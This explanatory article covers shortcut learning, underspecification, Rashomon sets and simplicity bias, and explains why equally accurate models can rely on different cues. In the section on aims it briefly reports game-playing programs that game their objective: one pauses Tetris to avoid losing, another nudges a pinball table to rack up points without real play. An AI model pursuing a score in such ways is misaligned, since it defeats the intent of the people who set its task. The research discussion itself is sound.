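# Why accuracy can stay flat while an AI system's reasons for its decisions change

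## What it means for a model's reasons to change

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, and its developers usually judge it by accuracy, the share of test cases it gets right. Accuracy does not measure how the model reached its answers. Two models can therefore be equally accurate while relying on different features of the input, and a single model can keep its accuracy through further training while the features it relies on change. These differences do not affect the score until the data change, which often happens after the model is in use.

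In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 object classes. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that converts a picture's local detail into a long list of numbers and applies a linear rule to them. The network scored 81.60% on horses and the Fisher vector classifier 80.45% in average precision, which measures how reliably a classifier ranks true horse pictures above the rest. The researchers then traced each score back to the pixels behind it. The network's score came from the horse, while the Fisher vector classifier's came largely from the bottom-left corner, where some of the horse photographs carry a small copyright tag.

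Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found the tag in about one fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting out the tag significantly lowered the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score but left the network's almost unchanged. Pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

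The two classifiers performed equally well on only a few other classes, such as chairs and sofas. Averaged over all 20 classes, the network scored 72.12% and the Fisher vector classifier 59.99%, so anyone choosing by the overall figure would have picked the network anyway. A model can also have different reasons for different inputs, and the Fisher vector classifier did not always depend on the tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped its relevance maps by similarity, they found four strategies for "horse", based on the horse with its rider, hurdles and other riding scenery, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide ones.

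### Why the test set gave no warning

Developers normally shuffle their data, train on one part and hold the rest back for testing. Because the model never trains on the held-out part, a good score there can't come from memorising alone. But the shuffle also gives both parts the same make-up, so an accident of collection, such as a tag on horse photographs, appears in both, and a rule that exploits it scores well on both. Data from the same source and in the same proportions as the training data are *in-distribution* (ID), often called "i.i.d." in the literature. Data with a different make-up are *out-of-distribution* (OOD), and moving a model to them is a *distribution shift*.

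Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. All three also work on an in-distribution test set, where the shapes appear in the same places, so you can't tell from the test score which rule the network uses. When the researchers put the shapes in other places, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned position. In *Shortcuts*, a plain-language article in the online magazine The Gradient, three of the same researchers note that shape and position are equally valid solutions given that training data. People expect the network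 to use shape because that is the rule they would use themselves.

### The decision basis

A model's *decision basis*, or its reasons, is whatever its output depends on. The output depends on something if changing that thing would have changed the output. This test comes from the philosophy of causation. David Lewis took a cause to be something that makes a difference to what would otherwise have happened (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, 2001). The interventionist version is closer to laboratory practice (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, 2023). On this version, C causes E if some possible intervention on C, affecting E only through C, would change E or the probability of E. For example, a man who takes birth-control pills does not become pregnant, but the pills don't explain this, because he would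 not have become pregnant without them. By this standard, the copyright tag is part of the Fisher vector classifier's decision basis on tagged photographs, but not part of the network's.

An intervention must act only through C, and this condition is easy to break. Cutting a tag out of a photograph leaves a patch in its place, and a classifier might react to the patch. The Ferrari example is useful partly because it involves adding a tag rather than removing one.

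Backups make it harder to tell which components contributed to a decision. In a standard philosophical example, two assassins take aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him, and the other, seeing this, holds back. The second would have fired if the first had not, so the dictator would have died anyway, but the first assassin still caused his death. Neural networks contain similar backups. Researchers often disable a component to see what depended on it, a method called *ablation*. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), this can understate a component's importance, because later components adjust and partly preserve the behaviour. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this effect by removing the main circuit first, then looking for components that were weak before and have become important. Finding that removing a component changed nothing is therefore weak evidence that it played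 no part, though the evidence is stronger if its likely substitutes were removed too.

A decision basis has three levels: the input features that matter, the internal mechanism that turns them into an output, and, for systems that act, the aim their actions serve.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) gives the example of a defendant whom two models both rate as high-risk. The most important input feature is prior convictions (38%) for a model built from decision trees, but age (42%) for logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the features. These percentages come from SHAP, a *feature attribution* method, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to one output. Across 24 datasets, the feature rankings differed substantially in more than a third of the comparisons between models with identical predictions. The true basis for the models'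 decisions was unknown, so these comparisons show that the attributions disagree, but not which are right. Still, as Thackshanaramana notes, SHAP values depend only on the data and on the function from inputs to outputs. If two models' values differ on the same data, their functions must differ somewhere, even where their final labels agree. For the same reason, SHAP cannot detect a difference in mechanism between two models that compute exactly the same function.

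Such differences in mechanism exist. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks on addition that wraps around, as on a clock face where 10 + 3 = 1, but with 59 positions. The networks learned to place each number on a circle. Some then used what the researchers call the Clock algorithm: add the two angles and read off the result, which requires multiplication. Others used the Pizza algorithm: average the two points, which gives a midpoint inside the circle, and find the pair of opposite "slices" in which the midpoint lies. This needs only absolute values. For inputs a and b, the score of a candidate answer c is

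Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is 2πk/59 for some whole number k. Both scores peak at the correct sum. The extra factor in the Pizza score shrinks when a and b lie nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint then falls close to the centre, where the slices meet. Networks make up for this by running several circles with different k at once. When Zhong and colleagues cut the networks down to a single circle, the Pizza network's accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of a − b, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on a − b at all. The input features are the same in both networks, since any correct adder needs both numbers. Only the mechanism differs.

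How different the two mechanisms are depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, a classical result about recovering a number from its remainders. Conversely, in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) obtained the same algorithm in networks that spread it over an effective 154 or 254 of a layer's 256 neurons. The more spread-out networks coped better when neurons were deleted, while the more compact ones adapted about twice as fast from addition to subtraction. A claim that a mechanism changed or stayed the same therefore means little without a stated level of detail.

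The *aim* is the outcome that a system's actions continue to serve when circumstances change. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program trained to play Tetris that paused the game to avoid losing. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe a network that scored without limit at a pinball video game by nudging the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a switch, without ever using the flippers. Saying that these programs have aims need not imply that they have wishes. It is also a claim about what would happen if things were different, in this case whether the programs' actions would serve a high score or good play if the two required different moves. Two agents could track the same ball on the same screen and differ only in their aims. Their moves may not reveal that difference until a high score no longer goes with good play, which makes the aim the hardest of the three levels to establish.

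### Shortcuts and underspecification

Geirhos and colleagues define a *shortcut* as a decision rule that does well on the training data and on in-distribution test data but fails on out-of-distribution data. The intended rule does well on all three. A rule that fits only the training data has overfitted.

A network can learn a shortcut only if the data contain one and the training method accepts any feature that separates the classes well enough. If nearly all the cows in a training set stand on grass, the network can identify cows by detecting grass, but it will miss a cow on a beach. Standard networks rely so heavily on surface texture that they classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues doubt that larger datasets will solve this problem, since large real-world datasets also have systematic biases. Changing the network's design sometimes solves it. For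 example, a convolutional network could not have learned the position rule for stars and moons, because it handles all positions in an image alike. The researchers acknowledge that their definition depends on people to decide which solution is intended, and that people can rarely write that solution down for complex tasks.

*Underspecification* is different, though the two often occur together. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) apply the term to a whole training pipeline, which includes the model design, training data, training procedure and held-out test. A pipeline is underspecified when it can return many models with equally good held-out scores. They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions and no way to choose among them. This can do harm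 when the models behave differently outside the held-out test, as they often do.

A shortcut is a fault in one learned rule, whereas underspecification is a property of the pipeline, which may produce a sound rule on one run and a shortcut on the next. A shortcut can arise without underspecification. For example, a classifier for skin lesions relied strongly on surgical ink because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink may carry information that the rest of the image lacks, in which case the best-scoring rule on such data has to use it, and one would expect every well-trained copy to share the fault. In an underspecified pipeline, copies that differ only in the random seed (the number that fixes chance steps such as the starting weights) score equally well on ID data but behave differently on OOD data, as D'Amour and colleagues found in every application they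 examined. Fixing the ink problem requires different data, whereas an underspecified pipeline may already be producing good models that its developers lack a test to identify.

### Retrained copies and one model over time

When a company retrains its model and deploys the new copy, it replaces one model with another, and neither model itself changes. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which equally accurate copies can differ. Under *predictive multiplicity*, they give different answers on individual cases, so the same person may get one decision this year and another the next. Under *decision-basis multiplicity*, they give the same answer based on different evidence, so someone who sees only the answers would not notice the difference.

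A single model can also change through further training, fine-tuning or compression. Sager and colleagues took a network that had already learned modular addition and trained it for another 30,000 passes through the data, using a rule that evens out the strength of the learning signal across neurons. The network kept the same algorithm but spread the computation over more of the layer, and test accuracy stayed above 95% throughout. Lapuschkin and colleagues saw a larger shift in networks learning the video game Breakout, where relevance to the network's decisions moved from the ball and paddle towards the tunnel that good players dig at the edge of the wall. Play improved over the same period, so the score did not stay flat.

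Findings about retrained copies show that the data allow a model to base its decisions on different things. Repeated measurements of a single model are needed to determine whether it shifts from one basis to another during further training.

### Interpretability and behavioural tests

*Interpretability* methods examine the model itself. Some are feature attribution methods, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, which exposed the copyright tag. It divides the model's output f(x) among the input pixels so that the shares R add up to the output, Σ R = f(x). Others study neurons and circuits, as Zhong and colleagues did, or use ablation. These methods have the great advantage of working on ordinary test data, before any shift has occurred, but they do not always agree. On the Breakout networks, relevance propagation showed the move towards the tunnel, while an older method based on gradients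 gave the tunnel no weight and so did not show the change. People can also miss shortcuts when they inspect the maps by eye. The deep network in the horse study recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding that the researchers had added to make the images square. The researchers had looked through relevance maps for all 20 classes without noticing this, and found it only when software sorted the maps into clusters. Apicella and colleagues add that an attribution map shows which features go with a prediction but does not by itself support a causal claim about the model's internal workings.

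A *behavioural test* changes the inputs or the conditions and infers the decision basis from the outputs alone. D'Amour and colleagues describe three sorts. A stratified test compares scores across subgroups of an ordinary test set. A shifted test measures the score on data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, such as by having added noise. A contrastive test alters a single example and checks whether the output changes as it should; the Ferrari with the pasted tag is one. Such tests check the counterfactual directly, so their positive results are hard to dispute. Their weakness is that somebody has to think of the right change. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by the colour of its walls, but lost the ability once experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint. In the horse example, the relevance map first drew attention to the tag. Behavioural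 tests also reveal little about mechanism, much as a drug trial can show that a drug works without showing how.

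## Theory: why an accuracy score cannot identify a model's reasons

Accuracy is an average, so very different patterns of right and wrong answers can produce the same score.

### Two equally reliable cues

Suppose a model has to answer yes or no, and the right answer is "yes" half the time. Each input contains a true cue, C, such as the shape of a horse, and a shortcut, S, such as a copyright tag. Each cue matches the right answer 90% of the time, and the two are independent given the right answer, so C is no more likely to fail when S fails. One model always follows C and another always follows S. The table shows the results for 1,000 typical cases, first under the training conditions and then after S has changed so that it matches the right answer only half the time.

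| | Training conditions | After S fails |
|---|---|---|
| C and S both right | 810 | 450 |
| Only C right | 90 | 450 |
| Only S right | 90 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 50 |
| Accuracy of the model using C | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy of the model using S | 90% | 50% |

Both models get 900 of the 1,000 cases right under the training conditions, but they give different answers on 180 (18%). A developer who replaced the C model with the S model would correct 90 errors and introduce 90 new ones, so the score would stay the same. After S fails, the C model still scores 90% and the S model drops to 50%, although neither model has changed.

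*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a general definition of a spurious cue that fits this example. A cue is spurious if it adds information about the answer beyond what the core cue provides during training, but adds none once the model is in use. In the example's training data, the right answer is "yes" 90% of the time when C points to "yes". This rises to 98.8% if S also points to "yes" and falls to 50% if S points to "no". After the shift, S no longer affects this percentage.

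### Mixing the cues

A model can also use both cues at once. If +1 stands for "yes" and −1 for "no", the model can answer according to the sign of aC + bS, where a and b are weights of zero or more. When the cues agree, the model gives their shared answer. When they disagree, it follows the cue with the larger weight. Accuracy is therefore 90% for any pair of weights, including equal ones if the model breaks ties by tossing a coin. Shifting weight from C to S leaves the score unchanged, even though 18% of the answers switch when b overtakes a.

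The model's confidence does change. Suppose the model outputs a probability of "yes" equal to 1/(1 + e^−(aC + bS)), and its developers measure *log loss*, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the right answer. A lower log loss is better. The weights below are multiples of ln 9, about 2.2, because a model using one cue that is right 90% of the time has 90% confidence at that weight.

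| Weight on C | Weight on S | Accuracy | Log loss | Accuracy after S fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90% | 0.325 | 90% |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 90% | 0.196 | 90% |
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.179 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 90% | 0.196 | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 90% | 0.325 | 50% |

Log loss changes when a model moves from using one cue to using a mixture of the two, even if accuracy stays the same. But log loss is symmetrical in the two cues, so the models with weights 1.2/0.8 and 0.8/1.2 have the same log loss as well as the same accuracy, although only one of them stays accurate after the shift.

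### Cues that never disagree

Now suppose S matches C in every case in the data, including the cases where both are wrong. The stars and moons in the previous section were like this, since shape and position were perfectly correlated. The C model and the S model then give the same output for every input. Their accuracy, log loss and subgroup scores are identical, because developers calculate these from the outputs. No test of outputs on that data can tell the two models apart, however many cases it includes. Developers need an input on which C and S differ, or some way of looking inside the model.

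The definition of a spurious cue also fails when S always matches C. S then carries no information that C lacks, so it does not count as spurious, even though a model might depend on it completely.

Cues that rarely differ are almost as hard to tell apart. If C and S differ in one case in 1,000, a test set of 10,000 contains about ten cases that can distinguish the two models, and their scores can differ by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

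### The disagreement bound

That last figure follows from a general rule. For any two models A and B tested on the same data,

accuracy(A) − accuracy(B) = P(A right, B wrong) − P(A wrong, B right).

Both terms on the right count cases on which the models disagree, so

|accuracy(A) − accuracy(B)| ≤ P(A and B disagree).

If the accuracy of two models differs by five points, they must therefore disagree on at least 5% of cases. But models with equal accuracy can also disagree, as the C model and the S model do on 18% of cases.

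Disagreement between two models also has an upper limit. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) includes a short proof that it cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, so two models with 90% accuracy can disagree on between 0% and 20% of cases. The two-cue models come close to the maximum because they are both wrong in only 1% of cases. In a similar example from *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024), replacing a model that has 90% accuracy with one that has 91% may change between 1% and 19% of the answers.

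The upper limit on disagreement is low for very accurate models, since two models at 99% accuracy can disagree on at most 2% of cases. But the limit applies only to their answers, and two models that never disagree on the available data can still rely on different cues, as the case of perfectly matched cues shows.

### The Rashomon set

Real datasets usually allow many more than two good models. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman drew attention to this and called it the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the set of good models formally. Choose a class of models F, a reference model f_ref, a loss function L and a tolerance ε. The *Rashomon set* is

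R(ε) = { f in F : E[L(f)] ≤ E[L(f_ref)] + ε },

where E is the average over the whole population. Nobody knows the population average, so researchers estimate it. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, a study of driving scenes, use the average loss on a validation set instead. What counts as a good model depends on the analyst's choices, and a looser tolerance or a broader class of models admits more of them.

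Fisher and colleagues then ask how much the good models rely on a given cue. They define the *model reliance* of a model f as

MR(f) = (expected loss of f with the cue scrambled) / (expected loss of f).

Scrambling gives each case the cue value of another case picked at random, which breaks the link between the cue and the answer but doesn't change how often each cue value occurs. An MR(f) of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the cue, and an MR(f) of 2 means scrambling doubles the loss. *Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest MR(f) among all models in the Rashomon set.

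If the loss in the two-cue example is the error rate, scrambling S leaves the C model's error at 10%, so its reliance on S is 1. The S model's error rises from 10% to 50%, so its reliance on S is 5. The model class reliance for S therefore runs from 1 to 5, even with a tolerance of zero, and the range for C is the same. With such data, a good model may use S heavily or not at all. A range from 3 to 5 would be more informative, because every good model in the class would then have to use S.

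Scrambling S has the same effect as the shift in the first table, so here model reliance exactly predicts the drop in accuracy. It can also distinguish the two models when C and S always match, because scrambling creates combinations of cues that the data lack. Fisher and colleagues also describe a conditional version, which measures reliance only on the information unique to a variable. When C and S always match, this version would give 1 for both models.

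They applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts have used to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. They could not inspect COMPAS, so they used records from Broward County to study models that predicted its scores relatively well. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score. Their conclusion assumes that at least one good model in their class relies on those variables as much as COMPAS does. They give procedures for linear and kernel models but leave neural networks as an open problem. Researchers instead retrain a neural network many times and measure the copies, which can give only a lower bound on the width of the range.

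*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers on such differences and proposes a general definition. Two models show *multiplicity* if they fall within a set tolerance of each other on every chosen performance measure but differ by more than a set tolerance on some other measure. The kind of multiplicity depends on what that other measure compares.

| Kind of multiplicity | What differs | Example |
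|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Answers to individual cases | The C and S models differ on 180 cases in 1,000 |
| Explanation | The explanations that a tool gives | One attribution map highlights the horse, another the tag |
| Procedural | Internal workings | The Clock and Pizza networks of the previous section |
| Fairness | How errors fall on different groups | S is always right for one half of the population and 80% reliable for the other |
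| OOD robustness | Accuracy after a shift | 90% against 50% once S fails |

About 35% of the papers dealt with predictive multiplicity, and only about 24% covered anything other than predictions and explanations. Explanation multiplicity is the closest of these to decision-basis multiplicity, but it compares the outputs of explanation tools, and two tools can disagree about a single model whose basis is fixed.

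### From possible models to trained ones

Neural networks usually learn by *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which starts from small random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the loss on a small batch of examples. This process reaches some models in the Rashomon set much more readily than others. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes an extreme case from neuroscience, where networks trained separately on the same task can all end up with effectively the same minimal solution, although others would work. Agreement among retrained copies is therefore weak evidence that no other solution would work.

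In the two-cue example, log loss is lowest when the model gives both cues equal weight, so a network that fully minimised it would use both. Several theories explain why networks often use mainly one.

### Simplicity bias

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of standard training to produce simple rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures simplicity by counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from one cue alone. If the cue is positive for one class and negative for the other, one piece is enough. If the classes alternate in k bands along the cue, the boundary needs k − 1 pieces.

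Their theorem concerns inputs of d numbers. One number is a one-piece cue, another is a three-band cue, and the rest are noise. Each cue alone predicts the label perfectly. The network has one hidden layer of k ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. With small random starting weights and enough samples, gradient descent quickly brings the test error close to zero. By then the weight on the one-piece cue is about 2/√k in every hidden unit. That is roughly √d times the weight on the three-band cue, which has barely moved from its starting value.

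Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments. In one dataset, a single simple cue appeared alongside 249 more complex ones. Scrambling all 249 complex cues left the network's ranking of the cases perfect, but scrambling the simple cue reduced it to chance. Networks trained without the simple cue learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy, so a lack of data or capacity doesn't explain why the first network didn't use them. The bias toward simple cues can also lower accuracy. When the simple cue was 95% predictive and the complex cues were 100% predictive, networks used only the simple one and scored about 95%.

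The researchers also built images by stacking a handwritten 0 or 1 on a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard vision networks classified these images by the digit alone, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy on the photographs without the digits. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits this task and reports that networks generally do respond to the photographs when the analysis focuses on their highest-ranked components. Both findings may be right, since a network can represent a cue that has almost no effect on its final answer.

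Stacked images make it clear to everyone what the two features are. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier work lacked a general definition of a feature, and they give a rigorous account for networks with one hidden layer.

### How easily a network can extract a cue

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's *predictivity* (how reliably it indicates the label) from its *availability* (how easily the network can extract it from the input). In their synthetic data, they made a cue more available by multiplying it by a larger factor before adding it to the input. They compared each network's reliance on the cue with that of the statistically optimal classifier.

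When both cues were 90% predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the gap in availability was large enough, they relied on it even if it was less predictive. Deeper networks favoured the more available cue more strongly. In images of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two cues, a standard vision network relied too much on the colour of the larger shape. This effect of size may help explain why classifiers so often use backgrounds, which fill much of a picture.

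Hermann and colleagues also derive the direction of the bias. Let a₁ and a₂ be the factors multiplying the two cues, and let μ₁ and μ₂ be numbers that rise with their predictivity. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the difference in reliance has the same sign as

(a₁μ₁)² − (a₂μ₂)².

If the cues are equally predictive, the bias is always toward the more available one. A 90% cue has μ ≈ 1.28 and an 85% cue has μ ≈ 1.04, so the bias is toward the 85% cue once its factor is about 1.24 times that of the 90% cue. In a linear network the difference is zero whatever the factors, so the bias comes from the nonlinearity.

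The derivation assumes a very wide network, whose output is approximately a linear function of its weights (the *neural tangent kernel*, or NTK, approximation). It also assumes little variation within each class and replaces the ReLU formula with a simpler curve. The difference first appears in the ninth derivative of the measure of reliance, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

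Predictivity and availability are also hard to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses a related measure and reports that a shortcut becomes more available as its correlation with the true label rises.

### Early cues that starve later ones

Simplicity and availability affect which cue a network learns first. *Gradient starvation* explains why it may never learn the others properly. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

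The mechanism follows from the loss function. With log loss, also called cross-entropy, each example changes the weights in proportion to the probability that the network still assigns to the wrong answer. This probability starts at about 0.5. Once an easy cue has reduced it to 0.02, the example changes every weight about 1/25 as much, including the weights that would have come to detect a second cue.

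*Gradient Starvation* (2020) states this formally. Let sᵢ be the strength of feature i in the data, and let zⱼ* be the network's response to feature j when training ends. Feature i starves feature j if

dzⱼ*/d(sᵢ²) < 0,

that is, if strengthening i weakens the final response to j. The paper proves that this happens when two features of unequal strength are slightly coupled. The proof assumes two classes and the NTK approximation.

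A small experiment illustrates the effect by training a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and vertical directions. After a slight shift opened a narrow gap between the classes, it used the horizontal direction and neglected the vertical one. Longer training, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curve, but penalising large outputs instead of large weights did, because this keeps the network from becoming so confident that the examples stop influencing its training.

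LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse ordinary SGD on a two-layer ReLU network without using the NTK approximation. The inputs are strings of d values, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether x₁ and x₂ differ (the XOR rule), so neither value alone predicts it. The shortcut x₃ equals the label except in a fraction λ of cases.

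Very early in training, the signs of the weights line up so that x₃ pushes the output in the right direction. The weight on x₃ then grows exponentially and soon determines the answer. It grows more slowly for most of the remaining training, while the small gradients on well-classified cases suppress the XOR signal. If λ is much smaller than 1/log d, accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut works and 0% where it fails. Overall accuracy is then about 1 − λ, which looks excellent. Without the shortcut, the same number of samples would have been enough to learn XOR.

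When λ stays constant as d grows, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified single-neuron analysis but no full proof. If λ is large enough, the weight on the shortcut rises and then falls, and some neurons learn the XOR signal. The network ends up with separate groups of neurons for the two rules, and the shortcut never disappears. In this setting, a single network changes the rule it mainly relies on during training, while its overall accuracy can rise by at most λ.

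### More data or a different optimiser

The same theory bears on what happens when developers retrain a model. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A rule costs a fixed number of bits to describe, L, plus D further bits for each of the N training examples, because its predictions are imperfect. The learner chooses the rule with the smallest total, L + N·D. It therefore switches from a simple shortcut S to a more complex cue C when N exceeds

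(L_C − L_S) / (D_S − D_C).

Suppose S is 90% reliable, C is 95% reliable, and the rule for C takes 1,000 more bits to describe. C saves about 0.18 bits per example, so the switch from S to C comes at roughly 5,500 examples. If both cues are 90% reliable, C saves nothing, and no amount of data from the same source produces a switch to C alone. A rule that combines the cues saves about 0.21 bits per example over either one, but only because the cues sometimes disagree.

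Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with colours and small watermarks that also predicted the label. Networks relied on colour when trained on little data and on the digit's shape when trained on more. In a second set-up, more data moved them from shape to the watermarks, which were highly predictive but took many examples to memorise. Additional data therefore made those networks less robust. Across settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The theory predicts a sudden switch, but the trained networks switched gradually.

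The optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates, can affect a model's reasons as much as the data does. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained networks on images of handwritten digits, each with one bright pixel whose position also indicated the correct answer. They then tested the networks on images where the digit and the pixel indicated different answers. Networks trained with SGD relied more on the digit, while those trained with Muon, a newer and faster optimiser, relied more on the pixel. The researchers also analysed simplified networks mathematically and found that gradient descent learns patterns one at a time, the strongest first, whereas a simplified Muon learns them all at the same rate. Neither optimiser is safer in general, since SGD learned the pixel first when the researchers made it brighter, and Muon then had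 the advantage.

### What the theory leaves open

In all of these experiments, training favours some cues over equally predictive ones, but no one measure of ease of learning covers them all. Shah and colleagues use the number of straight pieces in a decision boundary. Making a pixel brighter does not change that number, although it reversed the comparison between SGD and Muon.

The proofs also concern small or idealised networks and cues that the researchers defined in advance. To calculate their switching points, Marty and colleagues trained a separate network on each cue with all the others shuffled. An ordinary collection of photographs comes with no list of cues to shuffle. Measures that work without such a list also have limits. According to *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, its availability measure cannot detect a shortcut that the network learns after another one.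 Marty and colleagues add that real tasks usually involve several partly predictive features that interact, and a network may then blend them, with no single dominant cue.

Finally, the formal results are about input features. They do not predict whether a network that adds numbers will use the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, since both use the same inputs, and they do not cover the goals of AI agents.

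## Retraining studies: equally accurate models that rely on different things

The theory shows that equally accurate models can rely on different cues, but not that ordinary training produces such models. To test whether it does, researchers train the same model design on the same data many times, changing only the random seed. They check that the copies score about equally on a held-out ID test, then compare them on *stress tests*, in which relying on different cues leads to different answers.

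Some of the differences in accuracy between copies are luck, because a test set is a finite sample that may happen to suit one copy better than another. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) illustrates the size of this effect. Across 1,000 fine-tunings of BERT-base, a Google language model, on a paraphrase task, the test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points. The estimated standard deviation of the error over the whole population of such sentences was only 0.21 points.

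D'Amour and colleagues therefore made three checks. They compared the spread of stress-test scores with the spread of in-distribution (ID) scores. They checked whether ID scores predicted stress-test scores, which would mean the copies were not equal to begin with. They also looked for differences too large or too regular to be noise. Changing only the random seed can reveal underspecification but tends to understate it.

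Their simplest example is a simulated epidemic. In a standard model of infectious disease, the number of infected people I changes at the rate

dI/dt = βI(S/N) − I/D,

where S is the number of people still susceptible, N is the population, β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, nearly everyone is susceptible, so I grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts reveal this difference but not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day. With the first pair, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and with the second, under 5%. When D'Amour and colleagues started the fitting procedure from different values of D, they got very different forecasts from the same early data.

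### Image classifiers and medical models

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection. The stress tests were ImageNet-C, which contains corrupted versions of the ordinary test images, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings and arrangements. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation across copies.

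| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

Changing the seed had almost no effect on ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy, but accuracy on pixelated images varied more than 20 times as much between copies. A copy's ordinary accuracy did not reliably predict its accuracy on damaged images, and its accuracy on one kind of damage did not predict its accuracy on another. BiT was more accurate than ResNet-50 on every test, but its copies still varied, and they varied more than ResNet-50's on images with altered contrast. On ObjectNet, ResNet-50's accuracy varied only about twice as much as its ordinary accuracy, so the seed's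 effect depends heavily on how the test images differ from the training images.

These scores show that the copies process images differently, but not which cues they use. D'Amour and colleagues came closer to identifying the cues when they retrained a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using records of 703,782 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Such records reflect hospital routine as well as the patient's health. For instance, most patients have a broad panel of blood tests in the morning, while staff order extra, narrower panels for patients they are watching closely. A model that relies on these routines may fail at a hospital with different ones.

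The researchers trained 15 copies, using three types of recurrent network and five seeds for each. All 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a 100-point measure of how well a model picks out the patients who go on to develop the injury. The researchers then shifted the time of day in the test records and removed blood tests not directly relevant to diagnosing the injury. Scores fell and spread out. In two copies that differed only in their seed, one's risk estimates changed far more than the other's, and their decisions mostly flipped for different patients or at different times.

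This experiment meets the counterfactual standard for a decision basis, because the researchers changed the inputs and saw the outputs change. It does not fully isolate the effect of hospital routine because, as D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge, kidney function varies over the day and the removed tests carry some medical information. In a preliminary follow-up, a model trained without the time of day did just as well on in-distribution data, so the copies did not need to rely on it to be as accurate.

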